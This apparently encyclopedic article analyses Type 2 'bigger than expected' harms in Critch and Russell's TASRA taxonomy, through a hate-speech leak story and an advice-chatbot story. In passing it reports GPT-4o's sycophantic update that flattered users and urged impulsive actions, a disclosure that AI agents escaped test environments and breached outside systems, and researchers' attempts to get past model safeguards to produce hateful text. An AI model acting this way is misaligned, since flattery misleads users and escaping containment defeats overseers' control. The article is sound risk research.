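# "Bigger than expected" AI impacts in Critch and Russell's TASRA taxonomy

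## The taxonomy and where Type 2 falls in it

*TASRA: a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI* (2023), by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, divides large-scale harms from AI into six types. Type 2, "bigger than expected" AI impacts, covers harm from an AI technology whose makers did not expect it to have a major impact on society. Critch and Russell illustrate it with two invented stories. In one, a company's test collection of machine-written hate speech leaks onto the internet. In the other, a free advice chatbot becomes far more popular than its makers planned.

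*TASRA* came out in June 2023, a few weeks after leading scientists and executives signed a public statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Critch (2023) announced the paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, and described it as partly a response to calls for more detailed accounts of how AI could go wrong. He pointed to a recent exchange between the prominent machine-learning researchers Andrew Ng and Yoshua Bengio.

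Critch and Russell also wrote the 2023 paper to widen the study of society-wide risk. Most earlier research, they write, studied a single advanced system that is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers or users do not share. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell pictured humanity as one person and its machines as one machine. He and Critch treat that picture as too simple, because harm can also come from several systems interacting, or from people misusing a system that does exactly what its user wants. By "societal-scale" harm they mean harm to a whole society or to a system such as finance or the global supply chain, as well as harm to individuals and groups if it is widespread enough, though they give no threshold.

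### The decision tree

The taxonomy takes its form from fault tree analysis, a method safety engineers use to check that they have thought of every way a system can fail. The engineer puts the condition to avoid, say a boiler bursting, at the root, and then splits the possibilities by whether the relief valve worked. Further tests, which can concern a component or a general condition such as room temperature, split each branch again. As long as the branches at every split cover all the possibilities, the leaves of the tree cover every circumstance in which the boiler could burst.

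Critch and Russell's decision tree starts from the condition that an AI technology has caused harm at a societal scale. Five questions about the technology's creators follow, and the sorting stops at the first "no".

| Question | Type if the answer is no | Examples in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Is a unified group, such as a company, military or social movement, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | The stock market "flash crash" of 2010 |
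| Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2. "Bigger than expected" | A lab leak; a surprisingly addictive open-source product |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | 3. "Worse than expected" | A popular product that creates problems and partly solves them, only for its own users |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | 4. Willful indifference | Pollution or misinformation as a side effect of seeking profit |
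| Are they primarily state actors? | 5. Criminal weaponization | AI built for terrorism |

Five answers of "yes" lead to Type 6, state weaponization, which takes in war, civil war and law enforcement.

The six types are defined by five conditions: the creators are unified (U), they expected a major impact (M), they expected a substantial risk (R), they intended harm (H), and they are state actors (S). Type 1 is not-U, Type 2 is U and not-M, Type 3 is U, M and not-R, and so on up to Type 6, where all five conditions hold. Any given case either meets a condition or doesn't, so every case falls under exactly one type. Type 2 doesn't depend on R, H or S, so a harm can be Type 2 whatever its creators thought about risk and whatever they intended.

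The guarantee holds only when each question has a definite answer. "Major", "substantial" and "unified" are matters of degree, and the paper sets no cut-off for any of them, so two people who accept the whole tree could still classify the same event differently.

Critch and Russell value a taxonomy for revealing new risks or recommending interventions, more than for being exhaustive. They point out that sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would cover every harm without being useful. They chose to sort by accountability (whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together, and whether they acted deliberately) because it bears on where to look for new risks and which policies might work. It also draws attention to harms that arise when many systems interact in ways nobody anticipated. Such harms still get little attention elsewhere. *The AI Risk Repository*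 (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) compared 74 frameworks for classifying AI risk and found that only 7% included risks from the interaction of several AI agents.

Harms of that kind go into Type 1. Types 2 to 6 all refer to what the creators expected or intended, and there may be no such expectation or intention when no institution is responsible for a technology. In the flash crash of 2010, for example, trading programs from many different firms reacted to one another and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, and it would make little sense to ask what "the creators" expected. Critch and Russell therefore call Type 1 a hedge against the possibility that the other five types don't cover everything.

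### What counts as "bigger"

Type 2 covers societal-scale harm caused by an AI technology that a unified group created without expecting it to have a major impact on society. The definition does not require the creators to have been careless or to have meant well.

TASRA describes Type 2 in two different ways. The figure that contains the tree describes it as harm from AI "not expected to have a large impact at all". The later discussion of the two stories says that what they share is a "much larger impact on society" than the creators expected. Under the figure's wording, the creators must have expected an impact too small to count as major, and the actual impact must have been major. The discussion's wording requires only that the actual impact be much greater than the creators expected.

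Suppose a company launches a homework assistant, expects 50 million pupils to use it, and has a billion within a year. Fifty million pupils is a major impact by any sensible threshold, so the answer to the figure's question about impact is "yes" and the case moves on to Type 3 or further. By the discussion's wording, however, it is plainly Type 2, because the assistant reached twenty times as many pupils as the company expected. Conversely, if a product's makers expect its impact to fall just short of "major" and it ends up just past that threshold, it is Type 2 by the figure, though few people would call the impact much bigger than expected.

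The tree as drawn needs the threshold. One could redraw it with the comparison, since "was the impact much larger than the creators expected?" is also a yes-or-no question and would leave the tree just as exhaustive. This has some merit, because a team that has tested and staffed for 50 million users is in real difficulty at a billion, similar to that of a hobbyist whose project takes off overnight. But one cannot keep both wordings, because the homework assistant would then belong to two types.

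"Bigger" also covers two different surprises. A technology can reach more people than its makers expected while doing the same thing for each of them, as when a reading app written for one school spreads to every school in the country. It can also affect a part of society that its makers never had in mind. For example, a translation tool might have as many users as its makers forecast and still cause large-scale harm because immigration offices have begun using it to decide asylum claims. A developer tracking user counts would notice the first surprise early but might never notice the second. Critch and Russell do not separate the two when they define Type 2, but their proposed remedies roughly match them, with behaviour that adjusts to the number of copies running for the first and limits on which features of society a system may influence for the second.

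The border between Type 2 and Type 3 is clearer. In Type 3, the makers correctly expected a large effect but wrongly thought it would be harmless. The paper's example is an email assistant, from a company with over a billion users, that gradually teaches people to distrust each other. In Type 2, the makers misjudged the size of the effect, and usually the harm as well, since few people release a product expecting it to hurt even a small number of users. Most Type 2 cases are therefore also worse than expected, and they count as Type 2 only because the question about impact comes before the question about risk.

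### Three cases at the borders

The order of the questions also has the odd effect of placing some deliberate harm in Type 2. A criminal gang might write a program that imitates the voices of relatives to extort money from ten chosen victims. The program then gets loose, copies itself and reaches millions of phones. Because the gang is a unified group and expected to affect only ten people, the sorting stops at Type 2, before the question of whether the gang meant harm. The extortionists end up in the same category as the well-meaning makers of the advice chatbot.

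The tree's question about intent is whether the creators meant to harm *anyone*, and the gang plainly did. Classifying the case as Type 2 is still defensible, because ten extortions are not a societal-scale harm and the gang neither planned nor foresaw the harm that did reach that scale. But the classification is also unhelpful by Critch and Russell's own test of usefulness, because their first recommendation for Type 2 is better professional standards among developers, which extortionists will not adopt. Asking about intent immediately after asking about unity would put the gang under criminal weaponization. The tree would still cover every case, because coverage in a tree like this doesn't depend on the order of the questions.

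A second difficulty is that a case's type can change over time, and the tree doesn't specify when to assess it. Makers who expected little impact at launch may notice six months later that their product is everywhere, and carry on. At launch the case is Type 2. Once the makers know about the growth but not about any damage, they expect a major impact and no substantial risk, which is Type 3. Once they also know about the damage and still change nothing, the case is Type 4, willful indifference. Critch and Russell describe much the same route in their discussion of Type 4, where some employees may detect that the impact is bigger or worse than expected but find it hard to change a very profitable strategy without some prospect of exposure or intervention from outside. A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, explains its "indifference" category in nearly the same terms and adds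 competitive races between developers to the list of pressures. In its account, however, the creators discover the problem before release, so they were never in Type 2. For a product already in use, it seems best to apply the tree to each period of harm separately, so that the same chatbot can cause Type 2 harm in its first spring and Type 4 harm by the autumn.

Open-source software, whose code anyone may copy and change, is hard to place between Type 1 and Type 2. The first question in the decision tree is who was accountable for *creating* the technology, but the description of Type 1 beside it is broader, covering cases where nobody is uniquely accountable for its "creation or use". The difference matters for one of the paper's stories, in which scientists publish an algorithm that predicts facts about people. Employers use it to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested, and the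 police use it to choose whom to investigate. As a result, people who cannot find work are arrested more often and become even harder to employ. The scientists are clearly identifiable as the creators, yet Critch and Russell place this story in Type 1. They place the advice chatbot, which is also free for anyone to download, in Type 2.

Repurposing alone cannot move a case into Type 1, because the figure lists "an unexpected repurposing of a research prototype" under Type 2. The types therefore can't be separated by whether people used a technology as its makers intended, as the chatbot's users did and the employers and police did not. The number of people involved probably matters more. A company that takes over a prototype and causes harm with it can be held to account, but there is nobody to hold to account if ten thousand strangers each change a few lines and the harm comes from all their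 versions together. The paper gives no rule for cases between those extremes, and Critch and Russell acknowledge some overlap, observing that their Type 1 stories already show technologies outgrowing the likely intentions of their first creators.

### Who knows what the makers expected?

Classifying a real event would require evidence of what a group of people had in mind, possibly years earlier. Revenue forecasts, orders for computing capacity, the size of a trial and internal messages can provide some of that evidence, but they may conflict. An engineer may think of a prototype as a toy while the sales department projects ten million subscribers, and the decision tree allows only one answer for "the creators".

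TASRA attaches no penalties to its types. If a regulator or a court adopted the scheme, though, developers would have good reason to say that they had expected little impact, because Type 2 sounds less blameworthy than Type 4. They would have even more reason to avoid making forecasts, since a written forecast could be used as evidence against them. But companies raise money by promising large effects, and one that told its investors it would transform education would struggle to convince a judge that it expected few people to use its product. The claim of surprise is most believable from academics and hobbyists, who had no investors to impress.

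An outside investigation may not establish what the makers foresaw. In the paper's Type 4 story, an employee brings in independent auditors to examine how the company is affecting its users, but they find no conclusive evidence because the company's automated testing system is too opaque to analyse. In negligence cases, courts can avoid this problem by considering what a competent person would have foreseen, whatever the defendant actually foresaw. Critch and Russell come close to this test when they describe the leak story as a case of developers "failing to adequately understand" how the impact would occur, since "adequately" implies a standard that the developers missed. Adding such a standard to the tree would remove deliberate ignorance from Type 2. It would also replace the factual question of what the makers foresaw with a judgement about what was foreseeable, which people would then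 dispute.

### Other ways of sorting the same harms

In 2015 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, classified the ways in which an AI system might become dangerous. As Slattery and colleagues summarise it, his scheme sorts dangers by whether they arise before or after deployment, and by whether the cause is external (somebody's purpose, somebody's mistake, or the environment) or internal to the system. Critch and Russell call this useful but not exhaustive, because it assumes that a system's creators share one intention. That objection is fair for "on purpose" and "by mistake", which both require somebody with a purpose, but weaker for danger from the environment. More important here, Yampolskiy has no category for the size of an impact. Type 2 and Type 3 harms would both most naturally go under "by mistake".

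The same is true of the scheme that Slattery and colleagues built on his. Their AI Risk Repository, maintained by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, is a database of 1,725 risks taken from the 74 frameworks mentioned above. For each risk, it records which entity caused it, whether it was intentional, and when it occurred. Each heading includes an "Other" category that covers what the main categories miss, much as Type 1 does for Critch and Russell. Among the risks coded for intent, 35% are intentional, 35% unintentional and 30% "Other".

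The Repository defines "unintentional" as an unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal. That covers both an advice chatbot that nobody expected to become popular and an email assistant that everybody expected to become popular but nobody expected to do damage, so it doesn't separate bigger-than-expected impacts from worse-than-expected ones. The Repository also treats wilful indifference differently from Critch and Russell's tree. It defines "intentional" as an expected outcome from pursuing a goal, so a company that foresees pollution and accepts it has caused the harm intentionally, whereas in the tree the company intended no harm.

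In their table of frameworks, Slattery and colleagues code each document as a whole, so Type 2 has no code of its own. The entry for Critch and Russell's paper shows risks from both humans and AI systems, intentional and unintentional, occurring after deployment or at an unspecified time. The absence of pre-deployment risks is a little surprising given the leak story, because Slattery and colleagues take deployment to mean use by end users as opposed to developers alone, and test data can easily escape before a product has any end users. Critch and Russell both gave feedback on the project, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*

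Later surveys tend to present the six types as one scheme among many. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists them as a taxonomy based on accountability, alongside others that sort risks by security domain or by timing and cause. The AI Incident Database, on its page *MIT*, includes the Repository's categories among the taxonomies for its collection of real harms and near-harms from AI, with the same three options for intent. Counting the Type 2 cases in that collection would require finding out, for each unintentional incident, how large an effect the makers had expected.

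## The Hate Speech Leak: harm from an accidental release

In Critch and Russell's first Type 2 story, a social media company wants a better tool for flagging hate speech. To test the tool, the company's researchers train a text generator to write hate speech in bulk. The generator produces unusually creative hateful arguments, which help the company build a very robust detector. Then the generated hate speech accidentally leaks onto the internet. People who want to incite hatred start reusing its statements as "scientifically proven insults", with a highly negative effect around the world.

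The story is only a few sentences long and leaves out how the leak happened and what the global harm was. "Scientifically proven" presumably means that the text came from a research laboratory, which a propagandist could boast about.

### What the company misjudged

The researchers deliberately created hateful text to test a piece of software, but failed to anticipate that people would pick it up and repeat it. The text's novelty made it useful for testing a detector, but also for people who wanted new insults.

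The story is Type 2 only if "the technology" means the generator and its output. If it means the whole project, the decision tree would put the leak in Type 3, "worse than expected", because a moderation tool on a large social network affects what millions of people can read, and the company probably expected it to have a major impact. Critch and Russell don't discuss this, but they write of containing AI systems "and their products", which suggests they had the text collection in mind.

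The detector's success also makes the story's ending less likely. Software trained on the leaked statements should recognise them easily, at least on the company's own network. The statements would have to cause harm on other platforms, offline or in reworded form, and the company could reduce even that harm by sharing its detector.

### Chernobyl and Tay

Critch and Russell expect researchers to take some care to stop AI systems and their products from "getting out". They warn that failing to contain "extremely impactful systems and data" could lead to disasters like the one at Chernobyl, the Soviet nuclear power station where a reactor exploded in 1986. The comparison fits partly because the reactor exploded during a safety test, which they don't mention. It fits less well in how the harm spreads. Fallout injures people directly and weakens over time, whereas a leaked text does harm only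 if people choose to use it. But they can easily copy the text, and nobody can recall the copies.

In a footnote to the story, Critch and Russell discuss Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day because users had got it to post racist messages. They cite it as evidence of how much trouble AI-generated hate speech can cause online. Critch and Russell suggest classing Tay as Type 3 or "perhaps Type 5" (criminal weaponization). It isn't Type 2 in their view, because Microsoft released it on purpose and meant it to interact with all of society. They take a similar view of later safety problems with Microsoft's Bing Chat.

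Type 3 fits Tay well because Microsoft wanted a large audience and misjudged what that audience would do. Type 5 is harder to reconcile with the decision tree, where it requires creators who intend harm, because the people with bad intentions in Tay's case were users.

### Hate speech written for research

The leak story assumes that research against hate speech produces harmful text, that the text leaks, that it gives malicious people something they could not easily get elsewhere, and that the added harm is large enough to affect a whole society. Documented cases support the first two assumptions much better than the last two.

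Researchers had built a collection much like the fictional one more than a year before TASRA appeared. For *ToxiGen* (2022), Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, about half of them toxic and half harmless. Detectors at the time often flagged harmless sentences for mentioning a minority, and they missed hostile sentences that contained no slurs. The team wanted training data to correct both errors. They gave GPT-3 example sentences to imitate and added the best results to the examples. The first toxic examples came from hate forums and Reddit. In the finished dataset, 98.2% of the statements contain no profanity or slurs.

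For about 14,000 of the statements, the team also steered GPT-3 towards sentences that an existing detector would misclassify. In a comparison of 250 statements, the detector misclassified 26.4% of those written with steering and 16.8% of those written without it. But steering made the toxic text milder. On a scale from 1 (benign) to 5 (very offensive), statements from toxic prompts averaged 2.97 with steering and 3.75 without. A collection built to get past detectors may therefore be less inflammatory than one built without that aim, which somewhat weakens the story's assumption that good test material is also good propaganda.

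Three annotators rated each of 792 machine-written statements, and in 90.5% of cases most of them thought a person had written it. They judged the statements about equally harmful whether they imagined a human or a machine had written them. The fictional collection differs from ToxiGen mainly in its arguments. ToxiGen's statements average about 90 characters, too short for much argument, and most of those that claim to state facts are not toxic. Newer models can write at greater length, so this difference is due more to the technology of 2022 than to any lasting limit.

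Hartvigsen and colleagues deliberately released the ToxiGen dataset and code to the public. They acknowledged that "bad actors" could use their methods to spread machine-written hate speech, but argued that ignoring the possibility would not make it go away. Training on ToxiGen improved a hate speech detector called HateBERT. Its scores on three collections of human-written text rose from 0.60 to 0.71, from 0.60 to 0.67 and from 0.47 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

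There seems to be no documented case of anyone using ToxiGen's sentences to incite hatred. That is weak evidence of safety, because most readers take the sentences for human writing, so their use would be hard to trace back to the dataset. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) were more cautious. When they repeated an earlier test of hate speech detectors in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, they generated about 5,000 new hateful texts and restricted access to them.

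### How material gets out

The best-known leak in AI involved LLaMA, a language model that Meta released to approved researchers in February 2023. Meta hoped they would help make such models more robust and reduce bias, toxicity and misinformation. Within days, the full model appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it.

In a June 2023 letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley described the harm known so far. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Stanford researchers had taken down Alpaca, a chatbot they built from LLaMA, after it gave false information and troubling answers. The senators also reported that LLaMA would answer requests involving crime, self-harm and antisemitism. They feared fraud, spam and harassment on a larger scale, but said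 the full scope of possible abuse "remains to be seen".

LLaMA is good evidence that restricted AI material can escape quickly, but not that such an escape harms a whole society, since fake dating profiles fall well short of that. Meta had also made an escape easier by giving copies to outsiders, any of whom could pass the model on, whereas the company in the story kept its text in-house. Material can also get out without a human leaker. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and broken into outside organisations' systems (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*).

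A leaked model is in most ways more useful to a propagandist than a leaked collection of text, because the collection is fixed, while the model can generate new text about current news, in any dialect and about any town. The leak would have been considerably worse if the fictional company had lost its generator as well as the text.

### Does a leaked collection still matter?

Hateful text was never scarce. *Beyond the pale* (2026), a study of the data used to train language models, found that about one in every 2,000 documents in its sample was extremist. The figure is a lower bound, and it is imprecise because the sample contained so few extremist documents. At that rate, a billion documents would include half a million extremist ones.

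People who want new text can now generate it. Researchers at the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 downloadable models for *The Safety Divide*, published in December 2025. They gave each model ten antisemitic or dangerous requests, making each request ten times. None of the models tried to refuse a request built on a well-known antisemitic conspiracy theory. When the researchers asked for Holocaust denial material, 14% of the responses contained harmful content. Overall safety scores ranged from 57 to 84 out of 100, excluding one OpenAI model that refused almost everything.

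These percentages are rough. The ADL identified harmful answers partly by searching for keywords, which can flag criticism of racism as racism, although its staff also reviewed responses by hand. It calls the study exploratory and the sample of models unrepresentative. People can also produce hateful content without downloading a model. In an earlier test of 50 hateful requests on four public video generators, the ADL (2025) obtained videos at least 40% of the time. It also ranked xAI's Grok last of six leading models at detecting and countering antisemitic and extremist content, according to an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026).

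Safeguards have improved in some models. Becker and colleagues got no hateful text from three of OpenAI's models, even when they tried to get round the safeguards. One was GPT-4, which had produced 312 hateful texts in the original study. A small downloadable model from Mistral wrote the most hateful text, and Vicuna, which other researchers had built from LLaMA, also wrote a great deal. OpenAI can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but no company can do that for copies already on other people's computers. A propagandist needs only one model that complies, so it makes little difference to the supply if the rest refuse.

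A leaked collection could still offer a propagandist some modest advantages. The material would already be sorted, and a company's best generator may write better than any downloadable model. The collection might also include statements that the company had found to fool detectors. Becker and colleagues confirmed that text altered to avoid detection still gets past current systems, though OpenAI's newer detector is slightly more robust than the old one. The laboratory origin would also impress some readers, and a propagandist can't get that from a home computer. These advantages shrink as downloadable models improve. The story was already somewhat dated when it appeared in June 2023, as ToxiGen had been public for more than a year and LLaMA had been circulating for about three months.

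### From more hate speech to harm across a society

Hateful users do make their own material with AI. *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces* (2025) reviewed 66 AI-generated images from a political board on the anonymous forum 4chan and classed 28.8% as racist and 28.8% as antisemitic. Some images may be in both groups. The sample is too small to show how common such images are, even on that board.

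The Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2025), a research group in Washington, provides larger-scale evidence from India in its study of AI-generated anti-Muslim images on X, Instagram and Facebook. It followed 297 Hindu nationalist accounts from May 2023 to May 2025 and found 1,326 harmful AI-generated posts (announced in *New Report*, 2025). Few such posts appeared in 2023, but the number rose sharply from the middle of 2024 as image generators became popular. The accounts drew 27.3 million engagements in all, according to *AI-Generated Images Fuel Surge Of Anti-Muslim Hate In India, Finds Report*, in the Free Press Journal.

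Engagement on that scale seems more than a minor nuisance. But the researchers chose accounts that already had a record of targeting religious minorities, so we can't tell from the figures how much hate those accounts would have spread without AI. Khan, one of the study's co-authors, told the newspaper that "AI is not creating new hate but automating existing hate". Much of the material repeated old stereotypes in more eye-catching pictures.

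A leak could cause harm on this scale only if a shortage of good material is one of the things limiting hate campaigns. The Indian accounts seem to have had no such shortage. They already had followers and familiar themes, and Instagram, where their posts did best, did little to moderate them. The realistic danger from AI-generated hate speech is therefore a large and continuing supply from ordinary tools, which no single leak would change much.

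### Who is accountable for the leak?

The leaked text harms nobody until malicious people use it, yet the decision tree classifies the case by what the company expected. This classification makes sense for prevention, since the company could have stored the text more securely or destroyed it after testing. It accounts less well for blame, because the people who spread the insults meant harm and the company did not.

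Critch and Russell's discussion of Type 5 makes the border less clear. Their examples include a delivery drone turned into a bomber and a therapy program altered to cause trauma, and in both the harmful intent comes from someone other than the creators. By analogy, the people who reuse the leaked hate speech could put the story in Type 5, as Tay's users might for Tay. The technical remedy that Critch and Russell propose for Type 5, scrambling a program's code so that nobody can take it apart, would not help here because hate speech does its damage by being read.

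The senators' letter to Meta shows how hard it is to classify harm from a real leak by what the creators expected. The senators wrote that Meta "should have known" LLaMA would spread widely and "must have anticipated the potential for abuse", but also that Meta appeared not to have considered the ethics of a public release at all. If Meta expected widespread use and serious abuse and went ahead anyway, any societal-scale harm that followed would be Type 4, willful indifference. If it never thought about either, the same harm would probably be Type 2.

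ToxiGen presents the opposite difficulty, because its makers wrote down what they expected. If a hate campaign used the dataset and did enormous damage, the case would be Type 2, because Hartvigsen and colleagues foresaw the misuse but probably not on that scale. It would then be in the same category as the case of the fictional company, which had not foreseen any misuse.

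## The Indulging Advice Bot: harm from unexpected popularity

In the second Type 2 story, the release is deliberate. A team builds a chatbot that helps people talk about stress in their lives and tests it for six months. The testers report a large benefit and almost never regret using it, so the team puts an open-source version online that anyone can download for free and run offline. It spreads much further than the team expected, until more than half of people aged 20 to 30 regularly use its advice.

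The bot often tells people to "get some distance from their stressors", and many of them start thinking about quitting their jobs or dropping out of college. Ordinarily the thought would pass, but they find that the bot has led several of their friends to consider the same thing, which makes leaving feel socially acceptable. Whole groups of friends leave together, and as a result public education suffers and unemployment rises.

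Each piece of advice in the story could be good, since a good counsellor might tell an exhausted student to take a step back. The harm depends on four conditions: far more people adopt the bot than its makers planned for, people act on its advice, its copies give similar advice to different people, and friends reinforce one another's decisions. The first has already happened with a real product. A large trial supports the second, though mostly for advice much less drastic than quitting a job. The evidence for the third is only indirect, and the support for the fourth is mainly reasoning about how groups behave.

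### Adoption beyond the makers' plans

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "low-key research preview". Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, but it had a million users within five days. The betting story comes from one employee quoted in "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI", an article by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel in *The Atlantic*. Willison (2023) reproduced the passage. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*, the *Atlantic* article drew on interviews with ten current and former employees.

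*Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (techyes, 2024) gives a slightly different account, in which most guesses in an internal poll fell between 10,000 and 50,000 and colleagues called a suggestion of a million wildly optimistic. In both accounts, most of the people who built or worked alongside the product were wrong by a factor of ten or more. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, told *MIT Technology Review* in March 2023 that he had expected ChatGPT to gain a following but not "this level of mainstream popularity" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

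OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Growth on that scale was no longer a surprise. The company had passed a billion users in July, later than planned, according to US media reports cited in CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. A harm that might have been Type 2 in ChatGPT's first week would not be Type 2 today.

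ChatGPT is a general assistant, however, and the story depends on people taking personal advice from a chatbot. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 66% of those under 30 used chatbots and 31% used them daily, but only 20% ever turned to them for emotional support or advice. In the story, more than 50% regularly use a single bot. Pew's 20% covers all chatbots and includes people who only occasionally asked for such advice, so the real gap is wider than the difference between the two percentages.

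Use among younger people is rising quickly. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% in an earlier survey. About as many, 19.8%, had received professional counselling. RAND describes the surveys as a year apart, but the gap was about nine months. The first took place in February and March 2025, according to Psychiatric News' *More Than One in Eight U.S. Youth Use AI Chatbots*, and the second in November 2025. Among those who had asked for advice, 43% did so at least monthly. They make up about 8% of the whole age group, which is probably the fairest figure to compare with the story's "regular users".

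### A use the makers weren't watching

ChatGPT's impact has also been "bigger" than its makers expected in the other sense, by affecting a part of life they had not been thinking about. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged "impulsive actions". OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

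OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained why the company had released the update. Automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reaction. One likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of the chatbot changes over time.

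OpenAI also wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use "wasn't a primary focus" at the time. The fictional team was in a similar position after its beta test. Both makers asked people whether they liked the product, and the people said yes. In RAND's survey, 92% of the young people who had sought advice also called it somewhat or very helpful, though RAND warns that this may reflect flattery more than the quality of the guidance.

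OpenAI expected ChatGPT to have a major impact, which points to Type 3, "worse than expected", rather than Type 2. The episode would be Type 2 only if "the technology" meant the update alone, which the company had expected to be "fairly subtle", and if those few days caused harm across a society. OpenAI's account doesn't establish that they did.

OpenAI changed the model's instructions within days, and fully restoring the previous version took about 24 hours. The fictional team gave up both options by releasing a program that runs offline. The team also might not know how many people were using its bot, because a program with no internet connection sends nothing back to its makers, and a download count would miss copies that friends pass to each other.

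### Do people do what a chatbot tells them?

The best evidence comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute. A representative UK sample of 2,302 people each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

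The 16-point difference is between personal advice and advice about hobbies, since the control group also talked to a chatbot and received some advice. No group went without a chatbot or talked to a human adviser. Someone who followed a suggestion to exercise more may have been about to do so anyway, so the trial can't be used to measure how many people did something they would not otherwise have done.

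The figure for careers is more relevant to the story. Among participants who discussed careers, 64.8% followed the advice, compared with 73.0% of those who discussed health. Younger participants and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow advice, which fits the story's young and enthusiastic users. People were also slightly more likely to follow advice when the model had personal information about them (77.7% against 73.6%).

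Luettgau and colleagues used a language model to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, and more than 60% of the time. This gives the story only limited support, because only seven participants appear to have received advice in the highest of the five categories, which would probably include "leave your job". The trial therefore shows that people act on ordinary advice from a chatbot, but provides little evidence about whether they would resign because of it.

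All the figures also rely on self-reports. Participants may have misremembered, or said they followed advice because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. The high rate in the control group makes this worry more serious, although misreporting doesn't explain why the rate was even higher for personal problems.

Following the advice did not measurably improve people's lives more than talking about hobbies did. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. The fictional testers' "large benefit" may partly be the pleasure of a good conversation. The trial also used a filter to block harmful replies, which would have affected only 0.09% of the model's messages. Such a filter checks one reply at a time, so it would let through the story's advice to get some distance.

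*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) describes a second trial, in which Soh and her team had young adults reflect on their careers for four days, either in conversation with a GPT-4o chatbot or by answering nearly identical questions in a written survey. They ran it first with 165 students and then with a national sample of 277 people, 224 of whom finished. In the national sample, the chatbot users ended up less committed to their career plans than those who took the survey, and slightly more doubtful about them.

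The differences were small, with standardised effects of -0.07 on two measures of commitment, -0.05 on another and 0.04 on doubt, where 0 means no difference. Chatbot users also scored a little higher on career flexibility, and a month later they were exploring a wider range of careers, which might be good for some of them. The daily surveys showed improvement in both groups over the four days, but the chatbot left people somewhat less settled than writing did.

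To find out why, Nepal and colleagues classified all 17,930 turns of the conversations. The chatbot had instructions to get participants to choose a goal, an obstacle and a plan. When somebody declined to choose, it almost always asked again, and the commitments it then obtained were the weakest in the data. Participants who received more requests to decide reported more doubt at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for initial doubt. But the chatbot repeated its requests because people hesitated, so their indecision may explain both the extra requests and the later doubt. This association was also the only one of 32 to remain significant after correction for multiple testing, and it was not significant in the smaller student sample.

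The result indirectly supports the story. The fictional bot encourages people to let go of their commitments, while the real one pressed people to make commitments and may have weakened them. If even a chatbot designed to help people commit can have that effect, its makers could easily misjudge whether their product will strengthen or weaken people's commitments. However, a small increase in doubt is a much smaller effect than resigning.

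### Copies that lean the same way

A thousand human advisers would give a thousand stressed people mixed advice. Some would say to stick it out and others to leave, and much of this would cancel out across the population. If those people consult copies of one system instead, any slight tendency in its advice pushes them all in the same direction. The advice can vary from person to person as long as it leans the same way, as "get some distance" does whether the stressor is an exam or a manager.

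The GPT-4o update is a real instance of such a shared shift. As it rolled out over two days, one change in training made the chatbot more agreeable for a very large number of people, which no change in the habits of human advisers could do. OpenAI itself made this connection, writing of "so many people depending on a single system for guidance". People use some chatbots much more than others. In Pew Research Center's survey, 61% of adults under 30 used ChatGPT, about twice as many as used Google's Gemini, the next most popular.

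The career conversations show that a model's behavior can persist even when its instructions change. Soh's team asked the chatbot to challenge people gently only in the second of the two studies, but it did so in 1.1% of its turns in the first study and 1.2% in the second. It also praised people about half the time, whether they were exploring options, describing a bad day or changing a plan.

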